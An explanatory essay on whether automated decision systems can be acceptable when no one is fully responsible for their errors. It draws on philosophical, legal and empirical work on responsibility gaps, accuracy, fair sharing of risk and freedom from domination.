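# Whether Automated Decisions Can Be Good When No One Is Responsible for Them

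## How a working process can leave no one responsible

An automated decision system is software that settles, or nearly settles, a matter affecting a person without a human judging the case afresh. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, lenders use them to score borrowers, and public bodies can use them to award or refuse benefits. They save time and labour on routine work. But when they make a mistake, there may be no person who deserves blame for it and no person who can explain it, which is usually not the case when an official makes one. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how serious this is, and about whether a process that decides quickly and accurately can be good when nobody is responsible for its decisions.

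### Two aid offices

*The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) describes a thought experiment in which a government is preparing a law that would let people of modest means apply for money. The government can employ officials to decide who qualifies, or it can install an AI system that processes and decides the applications alone. The officials and the system are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of error in the same proportions. To use invented figures, either might handle 10,000 applications a year, wrongly refuse 200 and wrongly pay 100. The wrongful refusals matter most here because each denies a qualified applicant money that the state owes her, while it is harder to name anyone wronged by an undeserved payment.

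The assumption of equal accuracy is artificial, and Mainz and colleagues acknowledge that critics think existing systems of this kind err far more often. But it means that if something still seems wrong with the automated office, the reason can't be that it makes more mistakes.

One of the 200, an applicant who met every requirement, got a letter of refusal. In the most minimal sense, being responsible for the letter means having caused it. In the staffed office, the official who decided against her caused it. In the automated office, the software did, along with everyone who built it, bought it and switched it on.

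Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch through no fault of his own, he caused the injury but does not deserve blame for it.

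Someone who deserves no blame may still owe an explanation. A person is answerable for a decision if others can properly ask her to give reasons for it and stand by them. An official misled by an employer's false statement can be blameless for refusing an applicant, but the applicant can still ask him why and expect a reply. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, treats both blame and the demand for reasons as aspects of responsibility. On his account, a person acquires responsibility through past conduct, and it permits other people to react to her in certain ways. He takes answerability seriously because it can bring a duty to explain and perhaps to apologise.

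Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to accept a penalty, and it does not require fault. A statute could require the ministry to pay the applicant her arrears even if no employee had done anything wrong.

Accountability is a relation between two parties, an actor and a forum. In the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which has become influential in writing about algorithms, the actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be an oversight committee, a government agency or a journalist. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that any such arrangement must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not have done the harm. Institutions may choose a corporate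 officer because of his rank or a firm because it has the money to pay, and a minister may have to account to parliament for a refusal she never saw.

People can also get responsibility wrong in practice. Mainz and colleagues distinguish between being responsible, being fit to be held responsible, and actually being held responsible. A ministry that sacks a clerk after a scandal has held the clerk responsible, whether or not the clerk deserved it.

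### Control, foresight and many hands

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have been aware of the relevant facts, including the possible consequences. Many writers relax the second condition and require only that she could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, so failing to think of an obvious danger is no excuse. On most accounts, ignorance that is the person's own fault is no excuse either. If John had ignored a conspicuous sign above the button, he could deserve blame for Mary's arm after all.

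Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some require a belief that this kind of event might occur, which in John's case means believing that Mary might break her arm. Others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. The dispute matters a good deal for a ministry that knows roughly how many wrongful refusals it will send out each year but not who will receive them, even if it seems pedantic in the case of John's gym.

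A single official who reads the file, applies the law and signs the letter can easily meet both conditions. If the work is divided, a lawyer might draft the eligibility rule, a designer lay out the form, a clerk enter the figures and a supervisor sign the letters in batches. Suppose the lawyer meant the applicant's own income, but the form has a box for household income. The clerk copies the figure from the form, the supervisor sees a total above the limit, and an applicant who lives with a well-paid brother gets a refusal. All four people contributed to the mistake, but each controlled only one step and none knew enough about the other steps to foresee it.

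The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he notes that the same problem occurs among the people who design an organisation. Those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known about it, though often they should have.

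Even when investigators find everyone who made a mistake, their combined blame may not match the harm. In the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) recounts the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals, on board or ashore, whose fault was serious enough to justify a penalty proportionate to the harm.

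This can happen even when few people are involved. In another of Pettit's cases, a committee of three at an employee-owned firm will cut pay to finance safety measures if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Suppose each member says no to a different question. Every member then opposes the cut, but it goes ahead because each question passes by two votes to one. Each member can truthfully tell an aggrieved employee that they opposed it.

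Thompson thinks it is still possible to find individuals who are responsible. There may be no one who caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but someone probably caused a failure to take the usual precautions at the well. A competent manager should also expect common patterns of fault, without having to predict which subordinate will commit them. In the aid office, this reasoning would point to whoever should have compared the form with the rule. Dividing the work reduces each person's control and foresight but rarely removes them altogether.

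### Systems that learn

An investigator with enough patience can reconstruct what four officials did, but software that learns from data leaves less to reconstruct. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) was the first paper to put the difficulty in those terms. Matthias had been a computer programmer before he moved into robot ethics, The Irish Times (2023) reported. The paper, which a fellow philosopher quoted in that article called "an obscure article in an obscure journal", is now well known.

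Matthias starts from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so can control it. An operator without control is not responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. If the vehicle instead steers itself, using what it has learned from terrain it has already crossed, and falls into the hole, the technician did not command the move. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle's decision was based on data it gathered after landing.

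Matthias then traces how programmers lost control, technique by technique. The steps carry over to the aid office:

- In a conventional program somebody writes every instruction. If the income limit is wrong, an inspector can find the line, and the error is the programmer's.
- An expert system draws conclusions from a store of explicit rules. The programmer no longer dictates the order of the steps, but anyone can still read the rules and correct them.
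- A neural network contains no such rules. Its designers train it on examples, such as the files of past applicants, by adjusting a large set of numerical weights until the outputs match the expected ones. Afterwards they can discover what it has learned only by testing it.
- With reinforcement learning the adjustment goes on while the system is in use, by trial and error. Mistakes are part of how it improves, and the designer has to permit them.

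By the last step, both conditions of blame, control and foresight, are weak. The engineers control how the system learns, but they can neither control nor foresee its output for a given applicant. They may well know its error rate, but Matthias dismisses this in a footnote. He argues that statistics do not settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible. This seems too quick, since a manager who expects 2 wrongful refusals in every 100 applications has foreseen something. Whether that is enough for blame depends on how specific foresight has to be. Matthias himself allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the product without properly advertising its dangers.

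Another of Matthias's premises fits the aid office badly. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle the tasks. But the imagined government has officials who would do the job equally well, so if it creates a responsibility gap, it does so by choice.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews with 27 AI professionals. One engineer said that in traditional software "it is clear that line 300 in a specific file caused the problem", whereas with probabilistic systems it is hard to identify anyone to blame. The paper concludes that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement itself changes. Interviews are weaker evidence that accountability is impossible than that practitioners find it difficult.

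Cooper and colleagues reach the milder conclusion that tracing bias is a technical challenge people can meet. In their account, learning and many hands still compound each other. One group frames the problem and selects the data, another chooses a type of model (often one that a different company has already trained), developers run the training many times and keep the version that scores best, and another group monitors it in use. Bias can enter early and grow along the way. They also worry that developers will excuse errors as inevitable. If testing suggests that a skin-cancer classifier will be right 94% of the time, its developers can dismiss any misdiagnosis as expected.

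### What counts as a responsibility gap

Himmelreich knew of no definition that gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a responsibility gap, so he proposed one. A gap exists if and only if a "merely minimal agent" does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot bear responsibility. His examples are computer programs, autonomous weapons and group agents, which are organisations such as companies or ministries. The last example is more controversial because other philosophers think group agents can bear responsibility as one body.

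The condition about agents excludes floods and landslides, which leave victims with nobody to blame but do not seem morally troubling in the same way. The aid system meets the condition if software can make decisions at all.

An official who refuses a qualified applicant would normally be responsible for doing so, but the official who received an employer's false statement had an excuse. Where a person would have had an excuse, the same error by software leaves no responsibility gap. The 200 wrongful refusals therefore produce fewer than 200 gaps.

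The remaining requirement is that no one is responsible. Mainz and colleagues quote the definition with the extra word "(fully)", so it requires only that no one else be fully responsible. Their case depends on that word because they accept that a government which chose the system is plausibly responsible in part for what the system does. Da Silva supports this looser reading. In the standard cases, some people bear some responsibility, and the problem is a mismatch between how much theories of responsibility can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. A responsibility gap is therefore a harm for which no one is fully blameworthy, though a person who had done the same thing would have been, and such gaps can vary in size.

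Himmelreich admits that his definition of a responsibility gap also covers the actions of animals, and he hesitates to call such gaps bad in themselves.

### The IBM slide

A much older and blunter statement of the worry, which circulates as a photograph of a typed page, is that a computer "must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) presents it as a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, but the evidence for that is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post, whose author said it came from internal IBM training in 1979. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for it several times without finding it, though branch offices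 apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability*, also calls the slogan hard to trace definitively.

The argument's premise is true, because a computer cannot appear before a forum or suffer a penalty. But the conclusion also requires either that no one else can be accountable for what the computer decides, or that someone else's accountability is not enough.

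People who judge decisions by their results would reject the conclusion anyway, because they think an automated office with 150 wrongful refusals a year is better than a staffed one with 200, whether or not anyone is to blame. Admirers of impersonal processes think it a merit that outcomes do not depend on any official's judgement or wishes in the particular case, and Mainz and colleagues add that a responsibility gap can be welcome because it spares officials from becoming wrongdoers. Some agree with the slide that a decision about a person requires a human being who can give reasons for it and stand by them. Sceptics about gaps reply that people chose, built and ran the system, and that some of them are always responsible for what it does. Others take a more institutional view, accepting that there may be nobody to blame but looking to law and organisation to appoint someone who must explain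 the refusal and put it right.

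## The view that results are what count

Someone may prefer the automated aid office because it wrongly refuses 50 fewer people a year than the staffed one. Applicants at the staffed office have an official to blame, but she will not think this does much to make up for the extra wrongful refusals.

On this view, accountability is a tool for getting good decisions. Officials who may have to explain themselves take more care, complaints reveal mistakes, and the threat of dismissal discourages laziness and bribery. Those are good reasons to hold officials accountable as long as they make the decisions. If software makes better decisions without any such threat, accountability no longer serves a purpose. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, calls this outcome-thinking and contrasts it with process-thinking, which focuses on how a professional or a machine arrives at a result.

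### A judge tested by its opinions

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, defended the view for courts, where it is hard to defend because people expect more from a judge than the right answer. He imagined a program that writes legal briefs well enough to win competitions against human lawyers, and argued that courts should in principle accept the same technology as a judge. He doesn't think it matters whether the program reasons as humans do. If a machine diagnoses illness reliably, hospitals should use it whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and he thinks the same is true of a machine that writes sound judicial opinions.

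Volokh proposes a "Modified John Henry Test" of whether a program is good enough, named after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average performers in some field carry out the same ten tasks. If success can't be measured objectively, a panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing which competitor is the computer. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to match the best one, since no employer could staff a whole office with people that good. Volokh compares this to self-driving cars, which only have to match ordinary drivers to be useful. The human competitors must come from the right pool, so a program meant to serve as a supreme court justice competes with experienced appellate judges.

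The panel judges answers to questions of law by how persuasive they are. A program that can write a persuasive argument for each side of a case needs only one more component, to compare the arguments and pick the most persuasive. Volokh reasons that if the experts find the resulting opinion persuasive, they have concluded that it is correct. He expects this to be his most controversial claim, and it does seem the weakest, because a program built to persuade might get better at winning over experts without getting better at law. He proposes a different test for findings of fact, where most of the aid office's mistakes would lie.

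Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. A program would first draft opinions for human judges to review, and if they kept adopting its drafts, it could start deciding cases itself. He worries mainly about practical problems, such as hackers and litigants who exploit glitches.

Volokh also requires his AI judge to publish explanations, because he doubts that anyone would trust verdicts without reasons. So his idea of a good result includes reasons, which the refused applicant in the aid office might welcome, but not a person who stands by them. The philosopher John Tasioulas has objected to Volokh on roughly that ground.

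### Noise

The human average can be measured, and for some public decisions it is embarrassingly low. In the early 2000s, a Colombian seeking asylum in the federal immigration court in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, an analysis of court records by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, found a similar spread in San Francisco, where the share of applicants refused over six years ranged from 9.4% to 97.1% depending on the judge. Differences between the judges' caseloads could explain some of that spread, but they are a weaker explanation for the Miami gap because that comparison includes only Colombians.

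Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, calls unwanted variability in judgement "noise" and traces it to three sources. Some judges are stricter than others overall. Judges also differ by type of case, so one may be reluctant to award benefits for depression but generous about chronic pain, while a colleague is the opposite. And the same judge may be harsher when tired or cranky. Sunstein says an algorithm has no moods and gives the same answer every time.

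The claim that algorithms are consistent fits a fixed scoring formula better than a language model, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions unless its operators prevent it. A consistent system can also be wrong. If the Miami court replaced all its judges with software that approved 5% of Colombian applicants, it would eliminate the inconsistency between judges but refuse many people who deserved asylum. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, such as by learning from discriminatory decisions, but thinks that properly constructed ones hold considerable promise for reducing it.

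Still, the asylum figures are a problem for the view that having responsible officials is enough. Judges in the same building were far from agreement, even though each could be identified by name and applicants could appeal.

Sunstein would compare the cost of errors with the cost of making decisions, and would consider an algorithm where human adjudicators are known to err and the algorithm errs less. He does not conclude that governments should automate whatever they can. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, likewise tell officials to proceed case by case and to look for demonstrable improvement on the existing process, which they describe as a human algorithm with its own faults.

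### Evidence that machines can do better

In medicine the improvement can be very large. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates several AI agents to question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The system started from the initial complaint and had to ask for everything else, as a doctor would. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The tests it chose would also have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians' tests.

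Volokh's point about comparing against the right pool applies here. Hospitals usually give cases like those in the journal to specialists or teams, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study compared the system with neither. The physicians worked alone. The system beat the average generalist by a wide margin, but the study doesn't show how it would compare with the specialists or teams who would usually see these patients. The patients were also simulated, and Microsoft plans an assessment at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their ordinary treatment.

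Most of the accuracy on the complex cases came from the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% with a short prompt and no team of agents. This is good news for someone who cares about results, because an advantage that comes with a general-purpose model is easy to reproduce. Someone who cares about answerability may be less pleased that a general model with a short prompt does nearly as well as a system whose design engineers can explain.

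A diagnosis is also easier to grade than many official decisions, because the published cases have known answers. An aid office can check an income figure against a payslip, but an asylum court often has no independent record of what happened to the applicant. Without one, it is difficult to say which of the two Miami judges was closer to the truth.

### A right to a human decision

Some lawmakers have given people a right to have a human decide. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computed risk score may not be the determining factor in judging whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

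Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks what could justify such a right. He limits the question to decisions that machines could plausibly take over, which are those that officials make in large numbers and for which there is enough past data to make good predictions. That takes in welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing but leaves out many trials. He then examines four possible grounds:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
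- The person affected has an interest in taking part in the decision and in the giving of reasons.
- A machine's way of deciding might be defective in itself, because it does not reason properly or does not treat the person as an individual.
- Automated decisions might have harmful effects on people other than the one they concern.

Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right. He argues in part that human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to. People design the software, choose its data and decide when to use it, so the dispute is over when a human gets involved. In the aid office, people exercise their judgement before the applicant has filled in the form.

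A right to a human decision can also leave people worse off. Huq recalls that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city gave it up in 2018 under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, after which it found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Huq means more than that, since he expects the right to deal with most complaints about due process, privacy and discrimination. The wrongly refused applicant would have a claim to a properly built and tested system, but no general claim to have an official read her file.

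One of Huq's own examples shows why someone who judges decisions by their results might want human review as well as automation. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Someone who cares about results can value that person for catching the error, but how often human reviewers catch errors has to be tested by experiment.

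### Tolerated failure and fair risk

Even the best system will refuse some qualified applicants. Engineers are used to this kind of problem, and in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) apply engineers' approach to autonomous weapons. They are replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that armies may not use such weapons because nobody could justly be tried for a war crime that one of them committed. Simpson and Müller think we shouldn't start by asking who is responsible for each death.

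They begin with the example of a bridge. Society must decide how reliable the bridge should be, weighing the cost of building it against its value, the expected harm if it fails and who would suffer that harm. They call the required reliability the tolerance level. The engineer must build to that level, an official must inspect the work, and drivers must obey the posted weight limit. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, which the standard did not require it to survive, the deaths, though tragic, may be nobody's fault. Building a stronger bridge would have wasted money that had better uses elsewhere.

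For some products, a single failure does not show whether the standard has been met. Simpson and Müller imagine a rule that no more than 1 in 1,000 patients may suffer hallucinations from an anti-malaria drug. If the drug is within that limit, nobody deserves blame when a patient hallucinates, because nobody had a duty to make the drug safer. The company may still be liable to compensate the patient.

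So far the argument could excuse almost anything if the benefits were large enough. Simpson and Müller prevent this by requiring that the risk be fairly shared, which they explain with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In it, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are likely to die. Lenman compares policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Anyone at greater risk than before? |
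|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 | – |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | No |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 | Yes, 1 million people |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | No |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 | No |

Policy F saves nine more lives than E, but by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. Nobody could justify that to them by pointing to the safety of the other 19 million. Policy G is also unequal, but everyone gains from it, and the less fortunate half do exactly as well as they would under E. H would be fairer, but if it isn't available, the people who gain least from G still have no good reason to refuse G.

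They argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G. The soldiers who stay at home escape the risk, while civilians on the other side still face some. That is acceptable only if those civilians are in less danger than they would be from an army of human soldiers, and only if the danger is as low as the technology allows. They acknowledge that experts disagree on the factual question of whether any weapon meets the first condition. They also leave other objections open, such as that these weapons would make it too easy to go to war.

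The same test applies to the aid office, again with invented figures. Of the 10,000 applicants, 8,000 qualify, of whom 7,000 have steady earnings and 1,000 have irregular earnings. The human officials wrongly refuse 2.5% of each group, or 175 steady earners and 25 irregular earners. One automated system wrongly refuses 1% of the steady earners but 8% of the irregular earners, or 70 and 80 people. A second system wrongly refuses 2% of each group, or 140 and 20 people.

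Anyone who only adds up the errors will choose the first system, with 150 wrongful refusals, over the second, with 160. Simpson and Müller's reasoning implies that the ministry should choose the second, because the first more than triples the risk for people with irregular earnings. They say they are not arguing from total welfare. Like Volokh and Sunstein, they think a decision can be acceptable even if nobody is to blame when it goes wrong, but they would not accept a system on the basis of its average error rate alone.

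### Whether gaps encourage carelessness

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps, if they exist, can arise only where people have taken proper care. He therefore rejects the common fear that gaps will make people careless, since careless people can still be blamed. He imagines an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what the vehicle would do, but she is plainly to blame because she should have tried to limit the danger. Someone who knows the danger is high and goes ahead, or who wants to cause harm, is also to blame.

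Königs adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even if they do not deserve blame for it. Lawmakers have had to decide who should answer for traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law passed in 2024 lets police send a notice of noncompliance, starting in July 2026, to the company behind the car, which can also get the software changed.

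Königs's argument works best for a single engineer. He deliberately sets aside the problem of many hands, which is a serious omission in the case of the aid office. Each of the four people there may have been a little careless, but not enough to deserve much blame. The deterrent is then weak even though nobody took proper care. Someone who cares about results has a reason to fix this, perhaps by putting one of the four in charge of the whole process.

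Sparrow also objects that it is disrespectful to kill people when nobody can answer for their deaths. Königs replies that what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention, and that an army can honour the dead in other ways. He suggests that the most powerful way to show respect for civilians is to do everything possible to avoid killing them, which might require autonomous weapons. This is persuasive if the weapons are safer, but less so in the imagined office where officials and software are equally accurate, because the applicant there would lose nothing by being given someone to talk to.

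Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he says that if the word "gap" already implies that something is wrong, his claim is simply that there are no responsibility gaps. The two therefore disagree mostly about what "gap" means. Huzeyfe Demirtas argues in a 2025 paper that the gaps are real, that older technologies produce them too, and that they are no reason to avoid AI.

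### Who sets the rate and who counts the errors

Someone has to decide whether 150 wrongful refusals are acceptable, and how many undeserved payments to tolerate in order to reduce them to 100. Sunstein considers how much error a government should accept, and says that an algorithm that pays a million deserving people and three undeserving ones is probably fine, while one that pays ten deserving people and a million undeserving ones is not. Real proposals fall somewhere between these cases, and measuring accuracy cannot settle how much worse it is to refuse someone who qualifies than to pay someone who doesn't.

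Somebody also has to measure the results. The ministry learns of a wrongful refusal only if the applicant appeals or an auditor reopens the file, and people who give up after the first letter are never counted. A ministry that wanted to look efficient could leave those cases uncounted. So the critic can say that the results view relies on people who must answer for what they have chosen and reported, even though it claims to do without them.

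Defenders of the view can accept nearly all of this. Simpson and Müller insist that public authorities have a duty to set the tolerance level and to license systems only after thorough testing, and that they are to blame for resulting deaths if they fail to regulate. Huq's right would let a court examine whether a system is good enough. Both proposals require people to answer for the system, but not for each separate decision. Defenders can say that even this accountability is worth having only because it keeps the results good.

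That position is coherent, but it puts a heavy burden on the refused applicant. Her letter may be one of the 150 that the ministry has decided to tolerate, or a sign that the system has started to fail. Like the patient with hallucinations, she can't tell which from her own case. She would need the figures for everyone else, and some assurance that they included people like her.

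## The view that impersonal decisions are better for being impersonal

Someone who judges decisions by their results can accept having no responsible official if the number of errors falls. Other writers consider the official's absence a benefit in itself, even if the number of errors stays the same. One argument is that applicants no longer depend on an official's goodwill. Another is that officials no longer risk wronging anybody.

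### Weber's office

The classic description of an impersonal process predates computers. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), the German sociologist Max Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine, and older forms of administration to production without machines. The official he describes applies calculable rules "without regard for persons". Unlike people who once bought their offices, this official doesn't own his post, and he is loyal to the purpose of the office rather than to a master. Weber wrote that a bureaucracy becomes more perfect the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that it removes love, hatred and other feelings that can't be calculated from official business.

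Bureaucracy replaced rule by favour, in which people's fortunes depended on a lord's sympathy or gratitude. Weber thought bureaucracy inevitably accompanied mass democracy, because people who demand equality before the law also come to reject privilege and the handling of matters "from case to case".

He also saw what people disliked about it. People angrily rejected the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict with reasons at the bottom. He suggested that this was perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic court would come close to it. He thought that formal equality did little for people without property, who wanted courts and offices to make their lives more equal. Because the bureaucracy isn't tied to any particular ruler, anyone who gains control of it can use it, and an occupying army only has to replace the top officials.

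### Freedom from an official's will

Weber doesn't explain why an applicant should mind depending on a kind official. Republican political philosophers, who take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome, give a reason. A Roman slave with an easygoing master might do as he liked most days, but only because the master let him.

Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds a general account on this example. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering can mean removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. In Pettit's terms she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by permission, even if she never learns of the employer's power.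 Theories differ on what makes such power objectionable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many describe it as lacking some control or limit.

Pettit thinks the law should protect people's basic liberties, which for him include access to material resources, well enough for them to pass the "eyeball test". People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. He doesn't expect the law to prevent every kind of interference.

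Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, apply this account to public officials. The usual republican protection against a powerful official is the rule of law, but someone has to decide which law covers a case, what it means and what it requires. If the law is vague, the official has discretion to choose between several permitted outcomes. Sparks and Jayaram argue that citizens still depend on the official's will for which of those outcomes they get.

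Pettit thinks discretion is acceptable if it meets four conditions, which Sparks and Jayaram take from his earlier work:

- People can contest the decision, and the authorities can punish abuse.
- People trust the decision-maker, by local standards of when trust is well placed.
- Citizens have equal influence over the laws that limit the decision-maker.
- Those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept or at least see as relevant.

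Someone who gets an unwelcome decision under these conditions has had "tough luck", in Pettit's phrase, and need not suspect that anyone wished her ill.

Sparks and Jayaram test this on police searches. They imagine that citizens with equal influence have adopted a rule letting officers search anyone they reasonably suspect, and that people can contest a search afterwards. Because "reasonable suspicion" is vague, the authorities will often defer to the officer. Sparks and Jayaram think the person searched still depends on the officer's will, however good his intentions. They add that governments find it hard to earn the trust that Pettit requires. Pettit could reply that discretion is unavoidable, since citizens would dominate one another if nobody administered the law, but Sparks and Jayaram think automation has made discretion avoidable.

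They argue that an automated decision system cannot dominate anyone because it is not an agent and has no will. It also applies its rules without discretion, so people can plan around them if the system is open enough. They also think it does better on the eyeball test, because the decision no longer depends on anyone's mood or on whether the applicant showed enough respect.

The point about planning depends heavily on the technology. An applicant can plan around a published income limit, but a neural network trained on past files gives her no rule to read. The claim that software is not an agent also fits awkwardly with the idea of a responsibility gap, because Himmelreich's definition of such a gap requires the software to be a minimal agent. Anyone who thinks the automated aid office both creates such gaps and frees applicants from domination must hold that software is enough of an agent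 to decide but not to dominate. That position may be defensible, but it needs an argument. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote in 2022.

### The will behind the software

One objection is that people choose what the software does, so if officials install a system that reflects their priorities, its decisions may simply carry out their will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then automation is an improvement, because the officials have to fix their criteria in advance and can't adjust them for an applicant they dislike. They quote the republican philosopher Frank Lovett, who similarly says that people who live under harsh but publicly known rules can make plans and need not curry favour with the powerful.

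They accept that many republicans will want more than this, so they set conditions for automation like those Pettit sets for discretion. The people's representatives, or officials they appoint, should introduce the system. Citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and the system should use only factors that everyone can accept. A bank's lending algorithm would fail these conditions if customers had no say in choosing the bankers, customers could not challenge a refusal, and the algorithm simply served the bank's interests.

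The right to contest a decision brings back some discretion if a person hears the appeal. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that appeals could be automated too. They think automating the first decision is worthwhile even if people still hear appeals, because a wrongful refusal can do harm before anyone reverses it.

Luise Müller (2023) argues in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule* that this misses the main problem. She accepts that less discretion can make rule more predictable and less discriminatory, but she thinks algorithms only limit how some people use their power over others, and those who deploy the system keep that power. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas 2025) starts from the same republican idea of freedom as Sparks and Jayaram and argues that AI systems in areas such as healthcare and public administration create domination. Developers and deployers make decisions that affect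 everyone else, the systems' opacity makes it hard to hold anyone to account, and wider social structures weaken people's ability to object.

Sparks and Jayaram disagree with Maas less than they seem to, because they describe what automation could do under good conditions, while Maas argues that those conditions are missing. On either account, an applicant is free of the official's will only if somebody controls the people who run the system. Weber's example of an occupying army shows the danger, and software would be easier for such an army to take over than an office full of clerks, who can resign or refuse.

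### Why rule by persons troubles equality

Some republicans deny that domination requires a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but the law would punish him effectively for attacking a man. She concludes that he does not dominate the men, because what matters is the unequal standing society gives its members. Vincent Chiao similarly argues that the worst thing about a law of slavery is that it declares one person inferior to another. If they are right, it may not help to remove the official's will from the decision. A benefits system that treats people from one district as likely cheats could give them a lower standing even if nobody intended it.

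Sparks and Jayaram respond by appealing to equality. Niko Kolodny, in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, argues that each of us has a claim not to be placed below another person in a social hierarchy. Someone can be above us because she has more power over us, because people generally obey her commands, or because she receives more respect and courtesy. Public officials and bosses have such power and authority, so their position needs to be justified.

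Kolodny uses this to explain some otherwise puzzling duties. Suppose a boss has good enough business reasons either to fire an employee or to keep him. The boss could fire him outright without wronging him, but may not say, "Unless you wash my car, you're fired". In another of Kolodny's cases, a boss gives two hours of overtime to one worker and none to an equally deserving colleague. The colleague has a complaint that he wouldn't have had if nobody had received overtime, even though giving nobody overtime would have done less good. Kolodny thinks that bosses and officials who use their positions in these ways put other people beneath them.

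Automating a decision removes the motive for favouritism, because software has no private ends to serve. But the software can still treat two similar applicants differently, for instance because of an irrelevant pattern in its training data.

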